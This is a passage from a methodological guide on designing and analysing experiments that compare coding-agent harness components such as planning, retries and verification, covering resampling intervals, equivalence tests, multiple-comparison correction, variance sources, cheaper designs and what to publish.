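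The team should calculate its intervals by resampling tasks, because repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence about other tasks. A program draws tasks at random with replacement, includes all runs of each drawn task under every condition, and recalculates the effect. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With 200 tasks run three times each and the same values as before, the standard error of a difference is about 2.4 points. Treating the 600 runs in each condition as 600 separate tasks would give 1.8 points. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) resamples by task in this way, so its intervals reflect its 24 tasks rather than its 4,644 valid runs.

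### Showing that a component makes no difference

Planning added 1.5 points in the invented data, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to +3.3. This gain is not statistically significant, but that alone doesn't show that planning is useless. In an early comparison of three harnesses on 58 chains, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* found no significant difference, but its intervals ruled out only differences larger than about 21 points.

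An equivalence test checks whether the data exclude every difference large enough to matter. The team chooses a margin in advance, here the 5-point threshold, and checks whether the whole 90% interval lies inside it. (A 90% interval corresponds to two tests, one for each direction, each with a 5% risk of error.) For planning, the interval runs from about 0 to 3 points, so the team can conclude that planning adds less than 5 points, but not that it adds less than 2. Liu and Han first set a margin of 10 points and tightened it to 5 after running the larger task set. Tightening makes the claim harder to support, so it is less worrying than loosening, but choosing the margin before the runs avoids this concern.

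Before removing the planner, the team should check how it affects cost. Fan and colleagues found that planning raised success for weaker models at extra cost. For stronger models, it mainly saved money by cutting repeated checks after an edit, with little change in accuracy.

### Many comparisons

Eight conditions form 28 pairs. If no component had any effect and the 28 tests were independent, there would be a 76% chance of at least one false positive. The team should therefore choose a few comparisons in advance, such as the three main effects, the interaction, and the comparisons with the sham plan and the fresh attempts.

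Holm's method corrects for these six. The analyst multiplies the smallest p-value by 6, the next by 5, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. Dan and colleagues report nine comparisons between pairs of harnesses. With Kimi K3, OpenCode solved 17 tasks that Pi failed, and Pi solved 6 that OpenCode failed, which gives p = 0.03. Two of the other comparisons have p-values below 0.001, so Holm's method multiplies this third-smallest value by 7. The result is 0.21, which is no longer significant. The two comparisons with smaller p-values, which both reflect Pi's poor results with Inkling, remain significant.

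Correction also requires more tasks. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a difference under the strictest of the six tests, the team would have to replace 7.85 in the formula with about 12.1, which raises the number of tasks from 620 to about 960. Main effects need fewer tasks because their estimates use data from all eight conditions.

### When more tasks help

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 harnesses, and estimated how much of the variation in outcomes came from each source. The shares are averages over repeated fits that each left out one model, and several small sources are not listed.

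| Source of variation | Share (%) | In the eight-condition design |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | 33 | Cancels, because all conditions attempt the same tasks |
| Benchmark | 26 | Cancels, because all conditions use the same one |
| Unexplained, including chance | 24 | Shrinks with more tasks or runs |
| How well a harness suits a task | 5 | Shrinks with more tasks |
| Model | 3 | Cancels, because all conditions use the same one |
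| Harness | 2 | Includes the kind of effect the team wants to measure |
| How well a harness suits a model | 1 | Shrinks only with more models |

Using the same tasks in every condition helps so much because the three sources that cancel account for about 62% of the variation. The 5% for the interaction between harness and task seems to conflict with Liu and Han, who saw no sign that a harness reliably wins particular tasks, but they had only 12 repeated disagreements to examine. The leaderboard also often pairs a specialist harness with a generalist one, and their tools can differ.

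More tasks help only if differences between tasks are what limits the conclusion. For ranking models on one benchmark, Hardy and colleagues define reliability as

σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(IM)/nᵢ + σ²(MA)/nₐ + σ²(e)/(nᵢnₐ)]

σ²(M) is the variance between models. σ²(IM) measures how much their relative performance changes from task to task, σ²(MA) how much it changes from harness to harness, and σ²(e) is the remainder. There are nᵢ tasks and nₐ harnesses. As nᵢ grows, the second and fourth terms of the denominator vanish, but σ²(MA)/nₐ stays. On a web-browsing benchmark with two harnesses, even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Across all nine benchmarks, the largest possible gain is about 0.10. Complete systems, each a fixed pair of model and harness, already have reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99.

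The eight conditions are also complete systems, and they all use the same model. Running more tasks will show more precisely whether retries help the team's own agent with that model, but the team needs to test more models to learn whether retries help coding agents in general. Suppose the true effect of retries varies between models with a standard deviation of 4 points. Comparing two conditions on 620 tasks with one model then estimates the average effect across models with a standard error of about 4.4 points, and adding tasks cannot bring that below 4. Testing five models on 124 tasks each takes the same number of runs and lowers the standard error to about 2.5 points.

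### A smaller design

With 620 tasks, the eight conditions need 4,960 runs, and the three extra conditions bring the total to 6,820. Liu and Han paid about $0.40 per run with Claude Opus 5.5 on their hardest tasks, while Dan and colleagues spent $2.90 per task on their Claude Code runs. At those prices, the experiment would cost between about $2,700 and $19,800, not counting the extra calls the components make.

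A team that can't afford all eight conditions can drop planning and run only conditions 1, 3, 4 and 7, for half the price. These four show what retries and verification add, separately and together. The estimates are less precise, and the interval for the interaction widens from ±3.5 to about ±5 points. In the invented data, the interaction in these conditions is 4 points, so the team could no longer distinguish it from zero. It would still see that the two components together add 11 points.

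It is tempting to keep all three components and run only conditions 2, 3, 4 and 8, known as a half fraction. The estimate for planning is then

[(52 + 63) − (54 + 53)] / 2 = 4.0

Planning's main effect in the full design was 1.5 points. The other 2.5 points in the half fraction's estimate are half of the interaction between retries and verification, which the half fraction can't separate from the effect of planning. A half fraction is safe only if the components don't interact, and a retry rule and a reviewer probably do.

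The smallest useful experiment compares condition 1 with condition 8, using the same tools in both. It shows that the whole package adds 13 points but not which part is responsible.

### What to publish

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every benchmark result come with a Harness Card, a short disclosure in seven layers. The card below covers the eight conditions.

| Layer | What the card states | What differs between conditions |
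|---|---|---|
| Execution | Container, memory, network rules, step and time limits | Nothing |
| Tool | Tool list, descriptions, output length, error format | `update_plan` |
| Context | Window size, how the harness shortens the history | The repeated plan or sham |
| Scheduling | Loop, stopping rule, retry rule | Planning and retry rules |
| Observability | What the logs record | Nothing |
| Verification | Reviewer's prompt and limits, final checks | The reviewer |
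| Governance | File permissions, human approvals | Nothing |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues intend the card to help readers find the source of a difference in scores, but the team can also use it to find and fix confounds before spending any money. The experiment has a confound if two conditions have different entries for execution or governance, or differ in any tool except `update_plan`.

The card's minimum fields omit the maximum reply length, the model's reasoning effort and the spending cap, all of which can change a score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues give the maximum reply length in a separate table, and in Liu and Han's experiment a reply limit cut off 34 of OpenCode's attempts. The team should add all three settings, along with the exact model version, the dates of the runs and the amount of tuning each condition received.

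The card describes the harness, so the results need their own record. The most useful part of that record is a file with one row per run, listing the task, condition, repeat number, outcome, cost and reason for any exclusion. With that file, a reader can recalculate every effect, find the p needed to calculate the next experiment's sample size, and apply a different rule for timeouts. The team should publish this file with the dated analysis plan, the logs and the results for every condition, including those where a component made the agent worse.
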